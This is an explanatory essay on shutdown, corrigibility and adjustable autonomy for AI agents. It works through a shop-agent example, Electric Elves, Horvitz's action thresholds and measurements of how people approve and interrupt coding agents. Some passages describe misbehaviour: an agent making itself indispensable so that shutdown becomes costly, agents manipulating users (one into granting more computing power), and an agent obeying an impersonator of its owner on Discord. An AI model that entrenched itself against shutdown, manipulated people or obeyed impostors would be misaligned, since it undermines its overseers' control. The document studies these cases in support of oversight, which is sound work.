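Now suppose the agent has moved all the shop's supplier accounts into a form that only it can use, so that shutting it down costs her 600 pounds on any night. On a bad night she loses less by letting it run and lose 500. She is still vigilant and the agent is still obedient, but the expected value falls back to −20 pounds. A cautious agent would not have made itself indispensable in this way. Shavit and colleagues raised the same worry on a larger scale, observing that nobody can shut down the global banking system without very significant costs.

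Carey and Everitt also asked whether an agent might do without instructions. They call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the person's information favours shutdown, whether or not anybody asks. A shutdown-aligned agent that is also cautious is beneficial too, and it does not need constant supervision. But the property allows one version of their chatbot to manipulate the user's request, work out what the user really wants and do the opposite of what the user asked. The results are good until the user comes to care simply about being obeyed, when the chatbot's expected value is −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

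Their test for this weakness is non-obstruction. An agent is non-obstructive if, after a person's values and behaviour change, having the agent still serves that person at least as well as shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves vigilance intact. This is a reason to want an obedient agent even if another agent would guess correctly today, since the shop owner may decide tomorrow to close for a fortnight.

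The guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1, and an owner who sleeps at night meets that standard only if the agent is off or never needs stopping. Both vigilance and caution also depend on what the person truly values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if developers had an accurate formula for those values, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. The three existing design methods they examined produce shutdown instructable agents only under strong assumptions. Their own method works in the model but requires the agent to understand obedience and vigilance.

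The definition also permits some manipulation. In one example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. Because the person is better off overall, a vigilant person would not need to ask for shutdown. Soares and colleagues' ban on manipulation has no such exception.

### Obeying a stranger

Carey and Everitt's model has only one person in it, so the agent never has to work out who is giving it instructions. An agent on a messaging platform may get messages from anyone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, includes a test in which a tester impersonated an agent's owner on Discord, a chat service. The tester changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name, and made requests that only the owner should make. In the channel where the tester and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent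 user ID did not match the owner's and refused.

The tester then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Without the earlier conversation, the agent judged who was speaking mainly from the display name and the tone of the messages, and made no further check. It accepted the stranger as its owner and began responding to requests such as a system shutdown without resistance. Shapira and colleagues describe this as preparation for privileged action, so the agent accepted a stranger's authority to shut it down but may not have completed the shutdown. They suggest that including the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would partly fix the problem.

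An agent that shuts down for anybody is obedient but not corrigible in Soares and colleagues' sense, which concerns correction by its programmers. Accepting strangers' commands can even weaken the control of the people who should have it. A stranger who can shut down the shop agent can leave the shelves empty, and one who can alter it can lock the owner out. An agent that checks identity and refuses an impostor's commands is therefore not resisting correction.

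A corrigible agent can refuse some orders, as long as it does not use refusal to escape correction. If the owner orders baby food that the manufacturer has recalled, the agent can decline, explain why and still let her replace its instructions or switch it off. FIPA's standard similarly let an agent turn down a request for a service but not a command to destroy the agent.

An agent can also obey every instruction to stop without being corrigible. If the shop agent hid its mistakes, the owner would not know to intervene, so its perfect record of stopping on command would mean little.

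Who should be able to stop an agent depends on how much harm a mistaken stop could do. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button because the hazard is easy to see and stopping is generally safe, although a sudden halt can injure riders. Shavit and colleagues suggested that society might want more than one party to be able to halt a harmful agent quickly, including the company that deploys it and the operator of the data centre where it runs. They also asked what restrictions would keep those parties from abusing that power by policing harmless uses.

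### Autonomy and the stop button in law

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", which recital 12 explains as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. This wording is close to Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 clause. Article 14(4)(e) requires a "stop" button for high-risk systems that brings them to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include some used in hiring and in running critical infrastructure, so the shop agent would probably not be covered.

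The definition and Article 14 do not contradict each other, because the definition concerns how a system can operate and Article 14 concerns what an overseer can do to it. Recital 73 also addresses resistance, calling for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. However, the stop clause sets no time limit, so a button that works too late to prevent the harm could arguably satisfy its wording.

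The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Perez counted a requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in a way to halt the system.

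The proportion depends heavily on what Perez chose to count. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on conversational and companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately. If they are left out, the figure is seven of twenty-seven. Several of the rest are voluntary documents that could not bind anyone. Perez also says the list is not a survey of every jurisdiction. These choices have less effect on the finding that, of the seven, only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others act on a service or its use, for example by letting regulators suspend a chatbot service.

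Those three laws also differ in who can stop a system. In Vietnam, after a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless there is good cause to refuse. Under the EU act, the stop button is for the organisation using the system and the person it assigns as overseer, and no public authority can press it.

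## Adjustable autonomy: deciding when control passes between person and machine

Laws that require a way to stop a system leave open how much it may do before anybody steps in. Designers choose that, and in a design with adjustable autonomy, the share of decisions left to the machine can change while it runs. The shop agent might order bread on its own, ask before spending more than 200 pounds, and make no decisions during the week when the owner takes stock. To study such changes, researchers first needed a way to describe how autonomous a system is at a given moment.

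### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew up a scale of ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. In their version, the computer does the following at each level:

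1. It offers no help, so the person decides and does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
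10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Up to level 5, a higher number means that the computer does more of the work. By level 6 it already chooses and carries out the action, so the higher levels mainly change what the person can do and know. The person loses the veto at level 7 and gets less information at levels 8 and 9. A single number therefore mixes how much the machine does with whether anybody can veto it.

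Suppose two shop agents place identical orders every night. One holds each order for ten minutes so the owner can veto it, which puts it at level 6. The other sends orders at once and emails her a receipt, which puts it at level 7. The scale doesn't account for whether an agent has a stop command. If the level 7 agent has one that works within a second, and the level 6 agent makes her veto orders one by one, she can stop a run of bad orders sooner with the level 7 agent, even though it ranks as more autonomous.

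Level 10 is ambiguous too. It could describe a computer that people cannot reach or one that does not stop when told to. Parasuraman and his co-authors refined the scale by applying it separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system could then rank high on analysis and low on action, but a high rank on action would still mean both that it does the work itself and that people cannot veto it.

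### Five roles for the user

A more recent scale, for AI agents, is based on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It sets out five levels and the controls that the user must have at each.

| User's role | What the agent does | Controls the user must have |
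|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when called on | Planning the work; starting or approving each action |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Passing control in either direction; a shared view of progress |
| Consultant | Does most of the planning and work, and asks for advice | Ways to give detailed feedback |
| Approver | Asks only when stuck or before consequential actions | Approving those actions; setting the conditions for asking |
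| Observer | Plans and does everything | An emergency off-switch |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing what the agent is able to do. Its example uses the same model, tools and request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at all five levels. When the user is an operator, she plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. When she is an observer, she makes the request and receives a finished report.

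An observer can read the activity logs but cannot give the agent input, pause it or redirect it. Her only control is an off-switch that ends all of the agent's activity, so the agent falls short of interruptibility in the broad sense. But a person can still stop the most autonomous agent that Feng and colleagues describe, which makes the top of their scale quite different from Sheridan and Verplank's level 10. Feng and colleagues leave open how to design the switch, what the observer needs to see to know when to use it, and what happens afterward.

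Oddly, Feng and colleagues list an off-switch as an essential control only for the observer. If a shop owner is an approver and her agent wrongly classes an order for 400 pots of yoghurt as too minor to need approval, none of the controls listed for her role lets her stop it, although most developers would presumably include one that does. Feng and colleagues do acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential, and that bored approvers may agree to anything.

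Their proposed test of autonomy also blurs the distinction they draw between autonomy and capability. An evaluator lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adds help in stages until the agent reaches a required score, and the amount of help it needed determines its level of autonomy. But an agent that runs unattended and does the job badly would need a lot of help to pass, so it would be rated as having low autonomy. The test partly measures what Bradshaw and colleagues called self-sufficiency, whereas their definition of autonomy concerns what the developer has arranged.

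### Electric Elves

At each of Feng and colleagues' levels, the developer decides in advance how much to involve the user. Researchers on adjustable autonomy studied a harder case, in which the agent chooses while it runs whether to make a decision itself or pass it to someone else. They call passing a decision from one party to another a transfer of control. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) described the question of when to transfer control as arguably the fundamental problem of the field, and they tested their answer in their own working lives.

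From June to December 2000, ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California made heavy use of Electric Elves, a system that gave each of them a software assistant named Friday. Friday ran day and night. It could reschedule a meeting when its user was late, volunteer its user to give a talk, and order lunch. It also tracked its user's location, partly through a GPS device attached to a handheld computer, and posted it on a web page.

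Friday often could not predict whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but questions interrupted her work, and she might not answer them, leaving her colleagues waiting in the meeting room. Earlier methods, including Eric Horvitz's rule for when software should act without being asked, did not account for a user who fails to reply.

The group's first attempt used decision trees, which are sets of branching questions that a program derives from examples. Friday recorded a dozen facts about each situation along with what its user wanted done. From these it learned one tree for choosing an action and another for choosing whether to ask first. When the second tree pointed to asking, Friday waited for an answer indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time waiting for news that never came. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday would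 decide by itself. Once the system was running around the clock, it failed in several ways:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had drawn too broad a rule from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly.
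- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk that he did not want to give, again after the time ran out.

In these cases, Friday made decisions it was not good enough to make, but it did not defy its user. It made them because its design gave it only two choices, to wait forever or to take over after five minutes.

### Strategies for handing over a decision

The remedy was a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of actions planned in advance that the agent works through until a person or an agent makes the decision. Some actions hand over the decision. Others change the team's arrangements, usually by postponing something, to allow more time. Scerri and colleagues write H for giving the decision to the human, A for the agent deciding, and D for a change such as a postponement. H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide", the rule the agent had followed when it cancelled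 the research meeting. HDHA means "ask, postpone, go on waiting for the user, then decide".

To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each, which is the same idea as the expected value of the ice-cream order. Let Q(t) be the expected quality of a decision made at time t by whoever then has control, in pounds or any other unit. Let W(t) be the cost of keeping everybody waiting until then, and P(t) the probability density of the decision coming at that moment. The expected utility is

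EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt.

The integral adds up the net value of a decision at every possible moment, weighted by how likely the decision is to come then. If the agent asks a person and takes the decision back at time T, the sum splits in two:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [h(t) − W(t)] dt + r × [a(T) − W(T)].

Here h is the quality of the person's decision, a is the quality of the agent's, and r is the probability that she has not replied by T.

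A postponement turns the team's clock back. If the agent postpones at time d, by an amount v and at a price c, then a decision at a later time t has a total cost of

W(d) + [W(t − v) − W(d − v)] + c.

The first term is the waiting that has already happened. The bracket is the waiting since then, at the lower rate that applied earlier, and c is the burden of the postponement itself, such as the annoyance of people who have to rearrange their afternoon.

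### Asking the shop owner

Suppose a wholesaler offers the shop a large lot of ice cream. The agent's records show that such orders are worth 100 pounds on average when the owner decides, because she knows about things like failing freezers, and 40 pounds when the agent decides. The offer gets worse with time, so waiting costs 10 pounds after one hour, 50 after two, and 150 after three or more. The wholesaler will hold the offer for an hour for 10 pounds. For simplicity, assume that the owner's replies arrive only on the hour, with a 50 per cent chance of a reply each hour.

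If the agent decides at once, the expected utility is 40 pounds. If it asks, waits an hour and then decides, the expected utility is

0.5 × (100 − 10) + 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 45 + 15 = 60 pounds.

If she has not replied after an hour, the agent could instead pay to hold the offer. The clock goes back an hour, so the next hour's wait costs 10 pounds instead of 40. By the end of it, the total cost is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 pounds. The agent then decides if she still hasn't replied:

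0.5 × (100 − 10) + 0.25 × (100 − 30) + 0.25 × (40 − 30) = 45 + 17.5 + 2.5 = 65 pounds.

The table compares these strategies with two others, and also shows the results for a night when the owner is probably asleep and the chance of a reply is only 10 per cent an hour.

| Strategy | 50% chance of a reply each hour | 10% chance of a reply each hour |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 40 | 40 |
| Ask, wait one hour, then decide | 60 | 36 |
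| Ask, wait two hours, then decide | 55 | 5.4 |
| Ask, postpone after one hour, wait another, then decide | 65 | 23.4 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | 45 | −27 |

The agent's best plan is to ask and then postpone if the owner is awake, and not to ask at all if she is asleep. Scerri and colleagues proved that no single strategy is best in every situation. In an experiment with randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases. Postponing helped most when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high.

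The effect of an absent owner also appears with robots. Scerri and colleagues describe experiments from 2001 in which Michael Goodrich and others gave remotely operated robots four control systems with different amounts of autonomy. The more autonomous the system, the less the robots' performance suffered when the operator neglected them. Scerri and colleagues reproduced the shape of those results with their formula, but they did so afterwards and chose the settings themselves.

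### Making the calculation for every situation

The formula assumes a fixed chance of a reply, but the users of Electric Elves moved around. They took five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstations and an hour to answer one on a handheld device. So the researchers gave Friday a Markov decision process, a model made up of possible situations, called states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any part of the past that matters.

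In the basic version, a state records who has control of the decision, whether that person or agent has answered, and the time. The agent can hand the decision to somebody, wait or postpone. For meetings, the researchers added details such as the user's location and the number of earlier postponements, which made about 2,800 states per meeting. Friday gained reward if the meeting took place, and more if its user attended. It lost reward for messaging the user, rescheduling and keeping colleagues waiting. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, which ruled out another run of 50 postponements.

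A standard method called value iteration then estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each state if it acts well from there on, and repeats the estimate until the values stop changing much. The resulting policy lists the best action for each state. Under one such policy, Friday asked its user about a meeting, waited when there was no answer, and then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

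Over seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. The group also auctioned the job of speaking at its research meetings. Software chose the speaker in five of the seven auctions, and a person intervened in the other two because of unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor.

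After the change of method, none of the four bad mistakes happened again, and the remaining errors were typically on the scale of asking the user a few minutes too early. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the new version was compared with one that had failed badly, Scerri and colleagues gave no error rates for either version, and they were among the users. They also admitted that user feedback was too subjective to show whether the decisions were the best possible. They reported that Friday's policies closely matched the strategies the formula recommended, but both relied on similar estimates of how people behave, so the match doesn't show that the estimates were right.

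Some users disliked having their location on a web page. Others adjusted to the agent by arriving a minute or two early for meetings, in case their Friday agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

### Who sets the level

In all of these calculations the agent treats the person as a source of better decisions. It asks her when it expects her answer to be worth the wait. Her right to decide has no value of its own in the formula, so an agent that overrates its own judgement stops asking. Suppose the shop agent wrongly estimates that its ice-cream decisions are worth 95 pounds instead of 40. Even with the owner awake, deciding at once now appears to be worth 95, and the plan of asking and postponing only

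0.5 × (100 − 10) + 0.25 × (100 − 30) + 0.25 × (95 − 30) = 45 + 17.5 + 16.25 = 78.75 pounds.

The agent places the order without consulting the owner, and the result is worth 40 pounds on average instead of 65. The error in the agent's estimate makes her involvement valuable, but it also keeps the agent from consulting her. A stop button avoids this problem because she can press it whatever the agent has estimated.

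Time pressure can also lead an agent to decide without asking a person. As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping the user's coworkers waiting, Friday's policy at first included more questions to the user, then fewer. At the highest penalties, Friday decided alone because the user might reply too slowly, even though its own decisions were poor.

Some Electric Elves users wanted a say in this reasoning, for example to be sure that Friday would leave the decision to them in particular circumstances. The researchers gave them a tool for entering constraints, which forbid or require certain states or actions. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others forbade it to act alone in certain situations. A user who knew she would always decide for herself when she was in her office at the time of a meeting could have Friday always ask her in that situation.

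Friday first avoids anything its users' constraints forbid, then satisfies as many of their requirements as it can, and only then maximises expected utility. It also rules out actions that could lead to a forbidden state several steps later. Scerri and colleagues proved that a policy marked as safe in this way has zero probability of breaking a prohibition. The proof assumes the model is accurate, so a Friday that misread its user's location could still break one in practice. Combining all ten of the users' constraints eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states but left Friday plenty of choices to make.

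A constraint does not let the user take over at any moment, because she has to foresee the situation and write a rule for it. It can also leave her colleagues waiting in the meeting room, as before, if she forbids Friday to act alone and then does not answer.

Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues later distinguished user-based from agent-based adjustable autonomy in *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (2006), and the same choice arises with LLM agents. Feng and colleagues would let an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and require a new certificate if its tools or surroundings change. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026) applies adjustable autonomy to groups of LLM agents, with the level depending on how much explicit symbolic instruction they receive. Less autonomy in this sense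 means relying more on instructions, which does not make an agent easier for a person to stop.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes "agency sliders" that would let people set an agent's level of autonomy from outside. The idea builds on earlier work that trained probes, simple statistical tests applied to a language model's internal activity, to detect what a chatbot had inferred about its user, such as age or education. Users could then change those inferences on a dashboard. The sliders would let people adjust an agent's rigidity, independence and persistence in the same way, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Because they act on the model's internal activity, they should be harder for a deceptive agent to get around than a monitor that reads what it writes. The paper proposes the sliders but does not test a working system. A lower persistence setting might make the shop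 agent give up sooner on a supplier who does not answer, but it would not cancel an order.

Only one of Feng and colleagues' five roles, the collaborator, explicitly has the power to take over the agent's work at any point. Users of Electric Elves had some of this power, since they could postpone a meeting from a handheld device or intervene in a running auction. The shop owner needs it if the agent correctly works out that she is asleep and orders the ice cream without asking, and she then wakes up and remembers a problem with the freezer.

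## Mixed initiative: when an agent should act, ask or be cut off

If the shop owner wakes and remembers the broken freezer, she has to interrupt a job the agent has already begun. In a mixed-initiative design, a person and a machine can each start, take over or stop parts of a shared task. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out twelve rules for such designs in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), and a test for when software should act unasked.

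Horvitz was writing during a dispute about how people should use computers. One camp, which included Maes, wanted agents that watch users and act for them. The other wanted better direct manipulation, tools that people operate themselves by clicking, dragging and typing. Horvitz wanted to combine the two. He thought agents often guessed badly what users wanted, acted at the wrong moment and gave people too few chances to guide them or improve on their results.

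### LookOut

Horvitz tried out his principles on LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. It used a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save. If it could not work out the day, it showed her the whole week. In one mode, an animated character asked the questions aloud and accepted replies such as "yeah" or "go away".

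Two of the twelve principles concern stopping. Users should have efficient ways to start and end an automated service, and designers should limit the harm from a poor guess, for instance by letting an offer expire. If the user ignored LookOut's question, the character waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and vanished. Unlike Friday in Electric Elves, LookOut could give up when it got no answer, because nobody else was waiting for a decision.

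### The threshold for acting unasked

Suppose a school emails the shop to ask about sandwiches for its sports day, and the agent considers ordering extra bread. Let p be the probability that the owner wants the bread. Horvitz gives each of the four possible outcomes a utility between 0 and 1. These figures are invented:

| | She wants the bread | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders | 1 | 0 |
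| The agent does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Doing nothing when she wants the bread is worth 0.4 because she can still buy some in the morning at a higher price. The expected utility of each choice is

order: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

do nothing: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p.

The two are equal when 1.6p = 1, so the threshold, which Horvitz calls p*, is 0.625. The agent should order the bread if it estimates a probability above 0.625 that she wants it, and otherwise do nothing.

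The same steps work for any four utilities. Let C be the cost of unwanted action, which is the utility of rightly doing nothing minus the utility of wrongly acting. Let B be the benefit of wanted action, which is the utility of rightly acting minus the utility of wrongly doing nothing. Then

p* = C / (C + B).

Here C is 1 and B is 0.6, which gives 1 / 1.6 = 0.625 again.

The threshold p* depends on the circumstances. Horvitz observed that an unwanted window is more annoying to someone deep in another task, which raises C and therefore p*. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, which raises B and lowers p*. On a large screen, the window covers less of the user's work, so C and p* fall.

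Now suppose the supplier lets the owner cancel an order free of charge until five in the morning, with one tap on her phone. An unwanted order is then a small nuisance worth 0.7 instead of 0. C falls to 0.3, and

p* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33.

The agent should now order the bread even if it is only 34 per cent sure. Because the owner now has a better way to stop the agent, it can reasonably do more without asking. In Horvitz's framework, an agent's operational autonomy can increase along with the owner's ability to interrupt it, although the 1995 definition, read literally, puts the two in conflict.

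### Asking first

An agent can also ask. Horvitz assumed that asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than doing what the user wants, because a question interrupts her and causes delay. Suppose asking is worth 0.85 if the owner wants the bread and 0.8 if she does not. At each level of confidence, the best choice is whichever of the three options has the highest expected utility.

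| Probability that she wants the bread | No easy way to cancel | One-tap cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 31% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 31% to 40% | Ask | Ask |
| 40% to 84% | Ask | Order |
| Above 84% | Order | Order |

If orders are easy to cancel, most of the agent's questions become unnecessary. If easy cancellation raised the utility of an unwanted order to 0.8 or more, the agent would never have a reason to ask. Horvitz also let LookOut's users set the utilities or the thresholds, so a user who hated interruptions could set the program to interrupt less.

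The lower threshold depends on the cancellation working. If the agent went ahead with half of the orders she cancelled, an unwanted order would be worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, and p* would rise to 0.65 / 1.25 = 0.52. An agent that still used the threshold of 0.33 would place many orders that it should not. Letting the agent act on its own is therefore justified only if it honours a stop.

The action must also be reversible. At most, LookOut prepared a calendar entry for the user to check, and even a wrong guess left her near the right place in the calendar. Present-day agents can send email or delete files. For those actions C stays high however quickly the owner can stop the agent, so under Horvitz's rule the agent should ask first.

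### Interventions short of an emergency stop

Horvitz's calculation treats one decision at a time. Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleagues developed a broader approach, coactive design, for people and robots that work together. The designer starts from their interdependence, working out what person and machine need from each other during every task as well as how to divide the tasks. Each should be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. The shop agent can order ice cream by itself, but only the owner knows that the freezer is failing. A coactive design would give her an easy place to record that, and would show her the pending order while it could still be changed.

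Incident reports support the emphasis on observing and directing agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and found that people most plainly lacked those two abilities. What people could see, stop or undo depended on the agent's setup as well as its model, so the same model could fail differently under different settings. Incident collections cannot show how common such failures are because they omit successes and unreported failures.

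The German researcher Thomas Herrmann is more specific about how people can direct a machine. He defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, and uses "intervenability" to mean that a system has an interface supporting the whole range of useful interventions. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. The levels are described below for an agent that makes separate decisions, such as ordering stock, using invented examples from a shop.

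| Level | What the person does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts a decision on hold | Delays the yoghurt order until morning |
| 2 | Rejects or changes one decision | Cuts 400 pots to 40 |
| 3 | Changes data or rules for one case | Halves the freezer space that the agent counts on for tonight's order |
| 4 | Changes data or rules to see what happens | Raises the minimum stock of milk for one delivery and watches the shelves |
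| 5 | Changes the rules for some future cases | Suspends ice-cream orders until the repair |
| 6 | Changes several linked decisions | Postpones all frozen goods, knowing that the bread comes in the same van |

Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them on users. Still, they show how many options there are between stopping an agent and letting it carry on. He argues that when restarting is slow and expensive, people avoid an emergency stop and instead put up with a bad process or find a way around it. Some lorry drivers, for example, switch off an automatic brake assistant that reacts to cars joining the motorway, then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann would give them a button that suspends the assistant for a set time.

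He also thinks interventions should be rare. If the owner cuts the yoghurt order every week, somebody should change the agent's settings for good.

An intervention interface does not replace a stop button, however, because in Herrmann's design the machine keeps running in the background and resumes control when the intervention ends. He even allows for a system that ends an intervention itself if it judges that the person is creating a danger. That may suit a car whose driver is steering towards a wall, but in the shop it would let the agent overrule its owner whenever it misjudged the danger. She would therefore also need a stop that the agent cannot reverse.

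### Stop controls on current agents

Many commercial agents offer much less than Herrmann's six levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n run autonomously but had no documented way to pause or stop them. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

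A missing entry doesn't prove that a control is missing. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour, and only 4 of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when invited to correct the entries. But an undocumented control is of little use to an owner who needs it urgently.

The controls also vary with the kind of agent. Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, which both operate a web browser, gave users no easy way to steer them once a task had started. Agents that work in a programmer's command line asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but a customer can set them to run unattended when an event occurs, such as a database change.

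### How often people approve and how often they interrupt

Several groups measured in 2026 how people use these controls, mostly with coding agents. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people with some 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for newcomers. (A turn is the agent's work in response to one message from the user.)

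Anthropic interprets this as a change of method: newcomers check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is roughly the approach that follows from Horvitz's threshold when the user can easily stop the agent. Users often interrupted for reasons other than danger, though. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and 17 per cent of interruptions came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

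*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the company, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5 per cent of turns. After the agent had finished, they corrected or rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46 per cent of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent.

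This last figure is much lower than the one in Anthropic's study, but the two sets of users may differ, since people who publish their logs are not typical. The gap between 3 and 46 per cent suggests that the agent asked too rarely, but doesn't prove it. Many complaints are about work that the agent understood but did badly, and a question would not have helped with those.

Pushing back also comes too late to stop anything. The typical turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake and stop it, while the longest 0.1% of turns ran for about 55 minutes or more. A programmer can discard bad code afterwards but may not be able to recover files that a command has deleted.

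People approve actions carelessly, so requiring approval for each one in advance is less safe than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests, though this rate alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off.

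Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the research firm replaced one approval request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier that Anthropic uses in place of approval requests blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

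Anthropic published these results to justify making that classifier the default, and the testers worked in a practice environment, so they might have taken more care with their own files. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), who had no product to promote, found a similar weakness in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not, so knowing about the risk was evidently not enough to make people careful.

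### Why a person who rarely intervenes does it badly

This problem is older than coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the work people do well enough and leave them to watch for failures and take over when something goes wrong. But people lose skills they don't practice, and they cannot stay attentive to a process in which almost nothing happens. When they do have to take over, the situation is unusual and requires more skill than the routine work did.

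Mica Endsley, who studied pilots and other operators, described how people who stop doing the work themselves lose track of what is going on and where it is heading. They notice faults late and then have to reconstruct the situation before they can choose what to do. Both delays add to the time it takes to stop the system, even if the stop button works instantly.

As an agent becomes more reliable, its overseer gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention, so she is less prepared for the failures that remain. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which supervision lapsed while the agent was still performing as expected. Bainbridge and Endsley wrote largely about trained operators of specialised machinery, but an agent's user may have no training and may have given it a vague task in ordinary language.

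The figures for Claude Code only partly fit this account. Experienced users interrupt more often than new ones, so they have not simply stopped watching, but how often people interrupt does not show whether they catch the serious errors.

Poor attention also changes Horvitz's threshold. In the bread example, one-tap cancellation made an unwanted order worth 0.7, on the assumption that the owner notices it before five. Suppose she notices only one unwanted order in seven, which is close to the testers' rate for dangerous commands. An unwanted order is then worth 0.7 / 7 = 0.1 on average, and

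p* = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

This is almost the same as the 0.625 threshold that applied when she could not cancel. The agent obeys the button, but she seldom presses it when she should, so having it justifies hardly any extra freedom for the agent.

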